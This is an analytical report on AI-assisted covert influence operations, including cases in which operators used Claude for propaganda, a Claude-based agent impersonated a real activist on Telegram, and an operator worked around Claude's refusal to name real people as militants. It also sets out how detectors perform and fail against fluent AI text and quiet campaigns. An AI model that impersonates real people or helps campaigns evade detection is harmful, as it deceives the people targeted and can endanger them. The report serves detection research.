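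A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui gave Claude topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings, graphics and posts. Most of this material supported the Central African Republic's government and Wagner and attacked France and the local opposition. The operator wanted it to read like the work of a Central African journalist, and Anthropic thought most of it did. Some of it also reached the national broadcaster, through a deal that traded airtime for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

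Claude also helped manage the staff. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and it wrote the criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operator scored the articles and asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political bias, the operator gave the criterion a neutral name and kept using it.

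This influenced real people's jobs, but a person had set the test and could ignore the answer. The employees also probably knew more about their employer than EBLA's Ghanaian staff did, because anyone who read such a contract would have noticed Russia's interest in the station.

In the most dangerous request, the operator asked Claude for material that named real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The operator also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry.

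Anthropic had the operator's prompts, which contained explicit political instructions, but identified the network only after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, whose people knew the local operation. The project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, the Russian network that may also be behind Dark Clark, and concluded that they were its local media coordinator. The operator resembles the man whose invoices showed Politology paying for Claude, though Anthropic does not say they are the same person. It rated the operation Category Four because local news outlets, as well as the station, carried its material. Claude made the content cheaper to produce, but the audience came from a station that had broadcast for years.

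### A copy of a real activist

An operation aimed at Iranians came closest to using AI inside a genuine movement. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people running the operation worked for the Council's official media outlets.

The operators used a shared AI agent named "Viktor", built on Claude, to copy a real activist's personal Telegram account. They had it read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn the writing style, then told it in Persian that it was now that person and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved.

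The operators had Claude analyse 51,944 messages from these conversations and compile psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The impersonating accounts sent one invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

Fake activists had talked to real ones before, as "Mary" did with Brendan Orsinger in 2018, but she had to earn the trust of people who had never met her. These contacts already trusted the activist being impersonated. The writing was unlikely to give the impersonation away because it imitated a style they knew. A contact might have exposed it by asking the activist, in person or through another account, about a conversation.

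It is harder to establish how much the AI decided. The agent kept long-term files of approved sources, banned words and other instructions, so it could keep producing content without someone directing every session. It must have chosen at least some of the wording in the live conversations. But a committee approved material, and staff passed corrections up to managers. Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked each message before the agent sent it, or who decided which contacts to approach.

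The title of Anthropic's case study says the operation used the agent to "recruit inside Iran", but the study describes no recruits. It gives good evidence that the agent talked to real people in politics, but much less evidence of what they did as a result.

The operators also co-opted the language of Iran's 2022 protests, replacing the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Their Instagram accounts avoided mentioning the group in early posts. They used AI-generated presenters who looked like ordinary Iranians to promote the programme of the Council's president, Maryam Rajavi.

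Anthropic found the operation through its own investigation, even though the accounts shared no infrastructure and did not visibly coordinate. Their owners used the same agent and set of instructions, and repeatedly mentioned the MEK's leadership and "our contract". Anthropic thinks someone was probably directing the work centrally but could not verify how much control they had. It rated the operation Category Two, but that rating is a poor guide to the danger for a person in Iran whose arrest history was in one of the operation's files.

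### Testimony for the United Nations

Another operator used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for two named people to give at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The operator made sure that neither speech mentioned the United Arab Emirates, and borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human-rights organisation so that the speakers would seem to be independent local witnesses. Anthropic linked the work with high confidence to Emirati government officials.

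Claude wrote under a persona called "Deadshot", following a file of instructions reused across hundreds of sessions. The file set out a plan to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and named senior Emirati officials as the work's intended readers. The operator chose the targets, paid for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied a real Swiss organisation's identity to publish reports. The work also included dossiers on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

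Anthropic's list of trends says the speakers delivered the testimony in a live session, but its case study says the company cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The case study is safer to rely on. The Council records its public sessions, so anyone with the drafts could compare them with what the speakers said.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the two people knew who was behind the speeches. Accepting help with a speech is normal, but this campaign was deceptive because it presented a government's text as independent testimony from Sudanese witnesses, even if what they said about the war was true. Staff at the real Sudanese organisation might have spotted the misuse of its name, but Anthropic again found the operation through its own investigation. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms.

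### Has AI recruited activists by itself?

No published case shows AI recruiting activists with little human direction. The closest example from an influence operation is the copied Telegram account, but people chose whom to impersonate and supplied the political positions. In the other four operations in Anthropic's September report, Claude mostly produced material for people to use.

| Operation | Claude's part | People's part | First lead |
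|---|---|---|---|
| Four accounts that supplied Russian state media | Turned source material into articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Chose the stories and published or broadcast them | Anthropic's own detection systems |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Drafted campaign plans, manuals, personas and lists of targets | Set the doctrine and distributed the material | Anthropic's own investigations |
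| Fake news supporting the Awami League, an opposition party in Bangladesh | Wrote headlines, false stories and image prompts in batches | One operator set up the system and chose its targets | Anthropic's own investigations |
| Posts supporting Kenya's government | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | One operator chose the topics, claims and hashtags | A tip from OpenAI |

One of the Iranian institutions ran a "content factory" in which dozens of real activists repackaged the security services' public statements, but Anthropic does not say that Claude recruited or directed the activists.

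The Bangladeshi operation was much more automated. Its program requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and Anthropic counted enough material for about 100 such batches. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them on YouTube well in advance. Once set up, the system needed little supervision. But making videos for strangers is far easier to automate than gaining an organiser's trust.

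The surveillance section of the same report has a better example of AI helping with recruitment. An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted information about Uyghur units in Syria's new army but spoke no Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played the part of an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the messages were convincing. The operator tried to recruit people who might have access to the units and offered to pay for reports.

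The operator was trying to recruit informants rather than activists, and a person directed the work throughout. But Claude let the operator hold conversations that would previously have required an Arabic speaker, and the same help would be useful to someone approaching a protest group. Hiring a translator would also have created another possible witness.

AI may have been less able to run such campaigns by itself than some of these cases suggest. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that the company's earlier Mythos Preview model still needed substantial human direction in simulated campaigns.

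The published cases also come largely from companies that can see what operators type. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, thinks CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, runs two modified versions of Meta's Llama model on its own computers to write its articles. If someone used a model this way to recruit activists, no AI company would have the conversations, so the first evidence would probably have to come from the activists.

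## What exposed each campaign

The table lists sixteen covert campaigns, exposed between 1967 and 2026, that hired real people, approached them or used a cause they believed in. The first lead is the earliest known clue that made someone investigate, and the year is when the main exposure took place.

| Campaign | Real people involved | First lead | Main confirming evidence | Who held that evidence |
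|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Student Association, 1967 | Student officers and staff | Human source: Michael Wood | Money: tax filings | Public tax files |
| African People's Socialist Party, 2022 | Party leaders and members | **Not published** | Operator record: Ionov's chats. Money: payments to the party | FBI |
| Internet Research Agency's American groups, 2017 | Activists, trainers and protesters | Human source: journalists, by June 2015 | Money: advertisements bought in roubles. Operator record: budgets and staff reviews | Facebook, prosecutors |
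| "Resisters", 2018 | Protest organisers | Infrastructure: an agency account among past administrators | Content: language errors | Public posts, once Facebook had named the pages |
| EBLA in Ghana, 2020 | Ghanaian staff | Coordination: contact with known Russian accounts | Human source: staff interviews. Infrastructure: page managers' locations | CNN, Facebook |
| Peace Data, 2020 | Freelance writers | Human source: an FBI tip | Content: matching portraits. Coordination: an editor's working hours | Public profiles, once Facebook had identified them |
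| Attacks on Lynas, 2022 | Critics of the company | **Unclear** | Coordination: posting patterns. Content: reused profile pictures | Public posts |
| HaiEnergy protests, 2023 | Hired protesters | **Unclear** | Infrastructure: hosting. Money: freelance hiring. Content: details in videos | Mandiant |
| Fake Scots, 2024 | Independence supporters | **Unclear** | Infrastructure: a shared internet address. Coordination: timing. Content: an odd phrase | Mostly public |
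| "Data Center Bandwagon", 2026 | Opponents of data centres | **Not published** | Operator record: prompts and work reports. Content: matching posts on X | OpenAI, X |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Possibly a few representatives in Israel | Operator record: requests for promotional posts | Content: copied articles | Public website |
| Radio Lengo Songo, 2026 | Station staff | Human source: All Eyes on Wagner | Operator record: prompts | Anthropic |
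| The MEK's AI agent, 2026 | An activist's contacts | **Not published** | Operator record: shared instructions | Anthropic |
| Testimony on Sudan, 2026 | Two named speakers | **Not published** | Operator record: a file of instructions | Anthropic |
| "Dark Clark", 2026 | Researchers, perhaps schools | **Not published** | Operator record: progress reports | OpenAI |
| "Bogus Bylines", 2026 | Newspaper and website editors | **Not published** | Operator record: prompts and internal reports. Infrastructure: location labels | OpenAI, X, Meta |

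Human sources supplied the most first leads, and text and images supplied none.

| Signal family | Supplied the first lead | Only confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Human source | 4 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 4 |
| Coordination | 1 | 3 |
| Operator record | 1 | 8 |
| Money | 0 | 4 |
| Content | 0 | 7 |
| Not published or unclear | 9 | |

The first lead is missing for nine campaigns, and filling those gaps could easily change this order. OpenAI and Anthropic found five of the nine. If all five were discovered through prompts, operator records would have supplied six first leads and human sources only four. Anthropic credits its own investigations for the MEK and Sudan cases but doesn't say what its investigators noticed.

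Some of the other entries are judgement calls. Journalists knew about the Internet Research Agency's American work by 2015, but its front groups came to wide attention only after Facebook disclosed the advertisements in 2017, so that row could also be classed as a money signal. OpenAI reports that the Burke Institute case began with AI-generated social media posts but doesn't explain why those posts stood out. A human-source lead, such as the FBI's tip about Peace Data, may itself have come from another kind of clue. Linvill's discovery of the Ghanaian accounts counts as coordination only because he explained what he had seen.

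### Why these clues came first

In at least four cases, investigators already knew the network or some of its earlier accounts. Facebook already knew some of the agency's earlier accounts when it found "Resisters", Linvill had a list of Russian accounts, and Mandiant was already tracking the networks behind the Lynas posts and the Washington protests.

Operators often return to the same links and tools. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compares the web links that Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns posted in different years. The overlaps suggest that successive campaigns from each country continued one operation. The later campaigns did not become more discreet. The 2019 Chinese and Iranian campaigns showed little or no near-simultaneous link sharing, but their successors did it about as much as the 2018 Russian campaign. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”*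 (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that came back to ChatGPT a year after OpenAI first reported it.

Tips from outsiders mattered when the useful facts weren't in the posts. Wood knew who paid the students, and All Eyes on Wagner knew who ran a radio station in Bangui.

Operator records are the most common confirming evidence, and they can also reveal activities beyond the campaign that produced them. According to NPR, the Dark Clark reports described activities that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. AI companies supplied six of the eight records that confirmed a campaign, but operator records can also be leaked. Journalists used Politology's internal documents to identify more than 60 Russian operatives and two companies that allegedly hid the foreign intelligence service's funding, according to Lautman.

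The cases differ in almost everything else. The agency paid for some advertisements in roubles one year and in dollars the next. The French agency's 70 news sites ran from a single installation, while the MEK's accounts shared no infrastructure. Anyone could see the accounts posing as Scots go silent, but the messages between Ionov and the party sat in private accounts until the FBI obtained them. Sources can even differ on where the first lead came from. Graphika credited Linvill with finding the Ghanaian network, while Facebook said it had found its part through an internal investigation.

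### A list of accounts from a South Korean court

Sixteen cases are too few to show how common any clue is. A better test needs a list of campaign accounts compiled without looking for suspicious posts, and a South Korean court published one.

Before the December 2012 presidential election, agents of South Korea's National Intelligence Service posted hundreds of thousands of tweets to help the ruling party's candidate, Park Geun-hye. On 11 December, an opposition congressman found one of the agents in an office used for the campaign and called the police. She locked herself in for more than 40 hours and erased over 180 files, but prosecutors recovered emails that listed accounts, passwords and instructions.

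Astroturfing means passing off an organised campaign as the work of ordinary citizens. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2020) searched a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012 for the listed accounts. It found 702 of them, with about 195,000 tweets. These accounts posted mostly in office hours and much less at weekends, when other Korean users were busiest. Their activity dropped suddenly after 11 December, just as other users began tweeting more about the approaching election.

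The agents were obviously copying text across their accounts. Of the roughly 100,000 original tweets by agents in the sample, about 45,000 had text that several of their accounts posted. More than half of these matching tweets went out in the same second, and over 85% within a minute.

The researchers then searched the whole sample for similar behaviour and found 834 more suspects. Fewer than 10% of these were still active when the researchers checked, compared with 40% of other accounts. This supports the method but doesn't prove it, because Twitter also suspends ordinary spam accounts. Keller and colleagues warn against treating everyone who retweets an operator as part of the campaign, since that would include any voters the campaign had persuaded.

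### Forty-six campaigns on Twitter

Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, extended the test to every campaign in the data that Twitter had released by February 2021. With the South Korean one, that made 46, of which they analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts in either of two situations:

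- **Co-tweeting.** Both accounts posted the same original message within one minute.
- **Co-retweeting.** Both accounts retweeted the same message within one minute of each other, and did this at least ten times.

On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had at least one such link. Even the Internet Research Agency's fake Black Lives Matter activists and fake Trump supporters belonged to the same connected network.

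To see whether real people behave this way, the researchers examined six sets of campaign accounts more closely. They matched each account with a user in the target country who tweeted about as often. In a stricter version, the matched user had also used the campaign's hashtags. Links were rare in both comparison groups. They were also rare in #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging vaccination. But that is only one grassroots campaign, and a movement that gives its members a prepared text to post at a set time could look very different.

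These results seem to contradict the table, in which coordination supplied only one first lead. This is partly because Twitter's data cover only campaigns run through Twitter accounts, whereas Peace Data's writers and the National Student Association's officers worked elsewhere. The 74% figure also applies to accounts that Twitter had already identified, so it measures how well coordination can confirm a campaign.

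Searching without a list of suspects is harder. In the South Korean sample, co-tweeting linked 2,001 accounts. The largest cluster had 730 members, of which 68 were known to belong to the agents. The clusters with no known agent accounts consisted of bots that tweeted about unrelated subjects or posted generic messages, such as requests to follow back.

Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from a much larger search in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*. They examined Chinese-language accounts that appeared among Japanese posts on X between May 2024 and March 2026, and flagged an account if at least half its posts used wording that several accounts shared and at least one of them kept repeating. They found 734,173 such accounts and about 495 million repeated posts, with overwhelmingly non-political content. Copied text is a good way to find organised posting,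 but most organised posting is not political.

Another worry about the 74% is that finding simultaneous posts in Twitter's data would prove little if Twitter had caught the campaigns by looking for them. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that Twitter released Iranian accounts in batches months apart even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted. GESIS's *It’s not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), the team's summary of eight campaigns, also suggests that Twitter was not looking for co-tweeting. The South Korean list avoids the problem because it came from the agents' own computers.

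### Why paid workers copy and keep office hours

The researchers explain these habits with principal–agent theory, which covers cases where one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different aims and knows more about the work. The organiser of a covert campaign wants the workers to pose convincingly as hundreds of citizens, but the workers want to be paid without the effort of inventing that many people.

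The organiser can count accounts and posts in minutes, but checking whether each persona is believable takes much longer. So a worker can meet the target by opening a batch of similar accounts and posting the same message from all of them. Putting the staff in an office makes it harder for them to slack off, but the accounts tend to go quiet when they go home.

The South Korean agents received their tasks at daily meetings and then worked from internet cafés. They regularly reported how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained, and gave their chief the passwords. Their supervisors do not seem to have rewarded them for believable personas, so they had little reason to create them.

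The theory also helps explain why operators write so much down. A boss who can't watch the work asks for reports to control the staff, as Wiredu did in Ghana, and those reports can then become evidence against the campaign.

Office hours are a weaker clue than copied text. The Internet Research Agency ran night shifts to match American time zones, and EBLA told its staff to post when Americans were awake.

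### Sincere activists and AI agents

Much of this explanation doesn't apply when the workers believe in the cause. Activists who would have written the same article unpaid don't need to copy it, and they post when they like. The Peace Data freelancers were paid, but they wrote under their own names and had reputations to protect.

Sincere people may still refuse to do what a sponsor wants, as the CIA found when Philip Sherburne tried to take control of the student association's international programmes. The sponsor then has to use money, requests or influence over appointments, which leave traces in bank records and private messages that a search for simultaneous tweets would miss. Ionov also reported to superiors, and his chats with them became evidence at the trial.

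AI agents can keep inventing people and reword a message for every account with almost no human effort. Operators therefore no longer need to copy text to save work, although a badly designed system may still produce copies, as the French agency's news sites did when they published nearly identical articles within three minutes.

Keller and colleagues argued in 2020 that even if each bot imitated a supporter perfectly, the bots could still look coordinated as a group because one person would be directing them. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even when nobody directly controls them. But coordination isn't a reliable warning sign, because the MEK's accounts did not visibly coordinate.

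People also oversee the software. Antoniuk reported that, according to OpenAI, Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Someone still had to convince a superior that the work was worth paying for.

### The campaigns missing from the count

All sixteen campaigns were exposed, several through mistakes. Foundations filled in their tax forms incorrectly, and an agency employee used the wrong account for seven minutes. Operators who avoid such mistakes may never be discovered, so the clues that exposed these campaigns may be much rarer among covert campaigns in general.

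Suppose that 100 campaigns are careless and 100 are careful, and that investigators catch 60% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. They would catch 65 campaigns, of which 60, or 92%, would be careless. Anyone who studied only the exposed campaigns would conclude that nearly all campaigns are careless, when only half are.

The same bias probably makes repeat offenders a larger share of the record than of all operators, because investigators who know a network's old accounts will find its new ones more easily than a newcomer's.

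There are many operator records from 2026 partly because AI companies were in a position to publish them. These companies can't see prompts to models that operators run on their own machines, and OpenAI notes that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models run this way.

Crude campaigns can also go unrecorded. X had suspended 96.79% of the accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues flagged, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so it could have removed a small political operation among the flagged accounts as ordinary spam.

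Undetected campaigns can also distort the comparison groups. Di Marco and colleagues use a public collection of state-backed campaigns in which only accounts the platform identified count as operators. If an undetected operator used the same hashtags, a researcher could include that account in the comparison group as a genuine user.

Twitter's data do contain some evidence of quieter accounts. About a quarter of the accounts in an average campaign had no co-tweeting or co-retweeting link, yet Twitter identified them anyway. It has mentioned tips from industry partners and law enforcement, and account data that outsiders can't see, such as internet addresses. The researchers' method would have missed a campaign made up entirely of such accounts, and Twitter would have needed one of those other clues to find it.

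## Which signals survive fluent AI text

Language errors and posts copied between accounts are content signals, and an operator with a good AI model can avoid both. Fluent AI text also weakens some coordination signals, but it doesn't directly affect who pays for a campaign, who logs into its accounts or who might reveal it.

| Signal family | Effect of fluent AI text | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
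| Content | Removes language errors and copied wording, but a message that many accounts repeat often still stands out | Mostly measured |
| Coordination | Weakened | Measured on AI-written test campaigns and on past campaigns |
| Infrastructure | Untouched | Inferred from cases |
| Money | Untouched | Inferred from cases |
| Human source | Untouched, though AI can reduce the number of people who know | Inferred from cases |
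| Operator record | Untouched, and prompts add a new kind of record | Inferred from cases |

None of the known first leads in the sixteen campaigns came from text or images, so losing content signals matters less than it sounds. But readers can't make up for the loss by learning to recognise AI text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people identified it correctly only 50 to 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single message can expose an AI-run campaign, since its accounts can push the same story in different voices and at different times. Real people can also post text that a campaign wrote for them. *IO Factory* simulates such campaigns but doesn't test a detector on them.

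### Invented campaigns among real Telegram channels

To test a detector, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign, and platforms can rarely tell them with certainty. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this in *TeleTwin* by adding their own campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers and can forward one another's posts. The messages date from March to August 2025, and many are about the wars in Gaza and Iran.

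The researchers added AI-written channels to their own copy of the Telegram data, usually ten at a time, and never posted anything on Telegram itself. Each channel imitated a real channel's voice and published ten ordinary news posts a day, along with posts that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

The team designed 20 campaigns and generated each one three times with new text. In some, every channel posted the same words. In others, the channels reworded the claim, split the work between English and Russian, or restated it in their own voices. Five detectors then gave every channel a score, based on how often its posts matched those of other channels:

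- **Identical text.** Two channels posted the same words within an hour.
- **Links.** Two channels posted the same web address within an hour.
- **Timing.** Two channels posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their usual activity would predict.
- **Similar wording.** Two posts within six hours of each other shared many words and word pairs.
- **Similar meaning.** A multilingual language model judged that two posts within six hours of each other meant nearly the same thing. It can match an English post with a Russian translation.

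Busy news channels produce many matches simply because they cover the same events. The detectors that count matching posts therefore adjust for volume:

**Strength of a tie = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by A × posts by B)**

Two large channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matching pairs have a tie of 0.05. Two small channels with 100 posts each and 20 matching pairs have a tie of 0.2, so the small pair looks more suspicious. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

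Antonakaki and Ioannidis used two main measures to judge the scores. One was ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Average precision is closer to an analyst's experience of working down a list from the most suspicious channel. At each campaign channel, it calculates what share of the list down to that point belongs to the campaign, then averages those shares. If a campaign's two channels rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, so average precision is 0.75.

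### Loud campaigns and quiet ones

The table gives the ROC-AUC of each detector for six of the campaigns, all with ten channels.

| Campaign | Identical text | Links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text and a shared link, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
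| Reworded, posted over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, posted over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Vague claim in each channel's own voice, four campaign posts a day | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Vague claim in each channel's own voice, one campaign post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The identical-text, link and timing detectors worked almost perfectly when their target pattern was present, and about as well as guessing when it wasn't. Some of their scores were below 0.5, probably because real news channels also copy one another. The similar-wording detector was more reliable, but its score fell to 0.63 for a campaign of only five channels.

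The detector, which looks for posts with similar meaning, caught every loud campaign, in which each channel made four campaign posts a day. It still worked when the posts were translated and when real news surged during the June 2025 war. It was less reliable on quiet campaigns, in which each channel made one campaign post a day. The vague claim wasn't the main reason, since a loud campaign with the same kind of claim still scored 1.00.

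At a ROC-AUC of 0.87, a typical campaign channel still ranked below about 25 of the 195 genuine channels. Average precision for this quiet campaign was 0.18, compared with about 0.05 for a random order. Over the three trials, only one of the 30 channels at the top of the lists belonged to the campaign.

An operator who posts less to avoid detection may also have less influence. In a debate simulated by He et al., 80 AI agents argued against 200 human-like agents. The AI agents shifted opinion when they posted in every round, but had almost no effect when they posted in every eighth round. When they stayed for 30 of the 50 rounds and then left, the shift remained, so a detector that needs many posts might catch them too late. This trade-off probably matters less inside a movement, where a persona can win one organiser's trust without posting much.

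*TeleTwin*'s results come from one kind of conversation in two languages. The campaign channels were two weeks old, and one AI model wrote all their posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis looked at two weeks of posts at a time, and a longer period might reveal a quiet campaign more clearly. The failures of the three simplest detectors are easier to generalise, because a detector that counts identical posts can't find a campaign that doesn't post any.

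### How many flags would be wrong

If an investigator lowers the threshold until the similar-meaning detector catches eight of the ten channels in the quiet campaign, it also flags 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 of 195.

**Share of flags that are right = 8 ÷ (8 + 32) = 20%**

Four out of five flags are therefore wrong. An analyst could still check 40 channels by hand, but a method with the same error rate would be useless for finding a rare campaign on a large platform. The table shows what would happen with 100 campaign accounts among a million.

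| Campaign | Campaign accounts caught | Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, with 16.6% of genuine accounts flagged | 80 | About 166,000 | 0.05% |
| Loud, with 0.3% of genuine accounts flagged | 80 | About 3,000 | 2.6% |

The 0.3% is the highest rate of wrong flags that Antonakaki and Ioannidis found for any loud campaign. It is based on about two wrong flags over three trials, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. For even half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most 80 genuine accounts, or 0.008% of them.

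These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because news channels on Telegram aren't representative of a whole platform. Investigators also rarely search a million accounts without a lead. If they start from a known account or a tip, campaign accounts make up a much larger share of those they check, which makes the same detector more useful.

The detectors also wrongly flagged some groups of channels more often than others. For the quiet campaign, the similar-meaning detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The similar-wording detector had a different bias, flagging five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war.

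The channels most at risk were those that relayed the same sources as each other. Activists who share a cause also do this, and Di Marco and colleagues note that shared identity and viral trends can align people's behaviour without anyone organising it.

### Why persuaded channels looked like members

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which AI agents played 100 of the real channels and could read and react to each other's posts. Another 20 channels, mostly Russian state media and officials, replayed their real messages. When some of the agents followed the campaign's channels, they began to repeat its claim in their own words. In each of two week-long runs with a reworded campaign, 15 of the agents playing real channels did this. When no agent followed the campaign, none repeated the claim.

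The similar-meaning detector compares posts but does not account for who influenced whom. A persuaded channel's posts match those of several campaign channels, which gives it strong ties to them and raises its score. In each run, the detector wrongly flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels.

But it also flagged about half of the other 105 genuine channels. The simulation shows how a detector can mistake a campaign's converts for its members. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen, though, because the simulated channels were far too alike, with a typical similarity score about 40 times that of the real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that real conversations could become more uniform as more people write with AI, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

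### How accounts behave

An account's actions might still be a reliable signal even if its words no longer are. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency and 11,965 ordinary users, all active between 2015 and 2018. For each account, it estimated a behavioural policy, which is the probability of taking each of six actions, such as starting a discussion, in each of 12 situations, such as having just received a reply.

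They trained one classifier on these probabilities and another on the text of the posts, then compared their macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of accounts caught, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the agency's accounts and the ordinary users. The behaviour classifier scored 94.9% and the text classifier 91.2%. With only an account's first three actions as input, the gap widened to 91.4% against 74.2%.

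Most of the agency's accounts started discussions or commented directly on someone else's post, and they seldom joined back-and-forth conversations. They may have avoided conversation because it takes a worker more time, and if so, an AI agent has less reason to avoid it. The classifier consistently missed three accounts that mostly replied to other people.

Schneider and colleagues tested equal numbers of agency accounts and ordinary users, which makes the task look easier than it would be on a platform. After ten actions, their best method caught 89% of the agency's accounts and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary users (211 of 2,475 in repeated tests). At those rates, a platform with 100 campaign accounts among a million would get about 85,000 wrong flags and 89 correct ones.

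Their method also depends partly on the text, since it uses a language model to sort replies into agreement, disagreement and neutrality. It had no advantage over text analysis when the researchers simulated an account that behaved like an ordinary user for half its history and like an agency account for the rest. This suggests the method may be less useful when a campaign works through a real activist's account.

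Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, studied how much an account's habits change over time. They turned each Twitter account's history into a string of symbols for actions, such as posting and replying, and for types of content, such as links and images. They split the string wherever the user paused for more than an hour and measured how much each session differed from the one before.

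Across 32 past campaigns, this method had an average F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.53 for looking for accounts that retweeted the same posts and 0.76 for looking for synchronised activity. Results ranged from 0.71 for a campaign linked to Qatar to 1.00 for one linked to China. This study also used equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts.

### AI personas and AI teams

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025), four small AI models played eight political personas and wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions. The personas kept to their assigned style and politics across very different topics. Olejnik suggests that this "excessive consistency" could help investigators detect AI-written accounts.

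The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it because it didn't compare the personas with human writers. A committed activist may also sound the same on every subject. The AI model that judged the personas' consistency was a version of one of the models that had written the replies. Two of the eight personas were noticeably less stable than the rest.

Consistency also depends on what a researcher measures. Ariyarathne and colleagues examined 1,140 automated Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. These accounts changed the kind of content they posted more than real users did.

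Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a small social network with 40 ordinary AI agents and 10 campaign agents. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but nobody told them how to coordinate. In one version, they knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they met regularly to vote on strategy.

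Knowing their teammates was enough to raise the share of the agents' reposts that went to one another from 82% to 96%, about the same as when they voted on strategy. Their writing hardly changed, because it was already very similar when they shared only a goal. In that version, the similarity of their posts averaged 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary agents.

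This suggests that AI agents with the same instructions could give themselves away even without copying text or talking to one another. But Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, and every campaign agent was told to push the same hashtag. The ordinary users were AI agents too, and *TeleTwin* found that simulated users can be a poor substitute for real ones. The MEK's accounts, which shared one AI agent, did not visibly coordinate.

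### Do past campaigns teach detectors about AI-run ones?

None of these studies trained a detector on political campaigns run by people and then tested it on campaigns run by AI. All of Schneider and colleagues' examples came from one agency between 2015 and 2018. Ariyarathne and colleagues' method did well on the ChatGPT accounts, with an F1 score of 0.94, but only after they trained it on other accounts from the same network.

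The available evidence suggests that a detector would lose accuracy. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that accounts in the same campaign changed their habits in similar ways, but the patterns differed between campaigns. They tested each account with a classifier already trained on the rest of its campaign, so their results are better evidence for finding missing members of a known network than for discovering a new one. *TeleTwin* also cites an earlier simulation, BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate against AI-run bots.

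Simple methods may still catch careless AI-run networks. Shared retweets and synchronised activity each scored 0.99 on the ChatGPT accounts, better than the more elaborate method and far better than on the 32 past campaigns. But that network was promoting scams, and its accounts often amplified one another, which a political operator who wants to befriend activists has no need to do.

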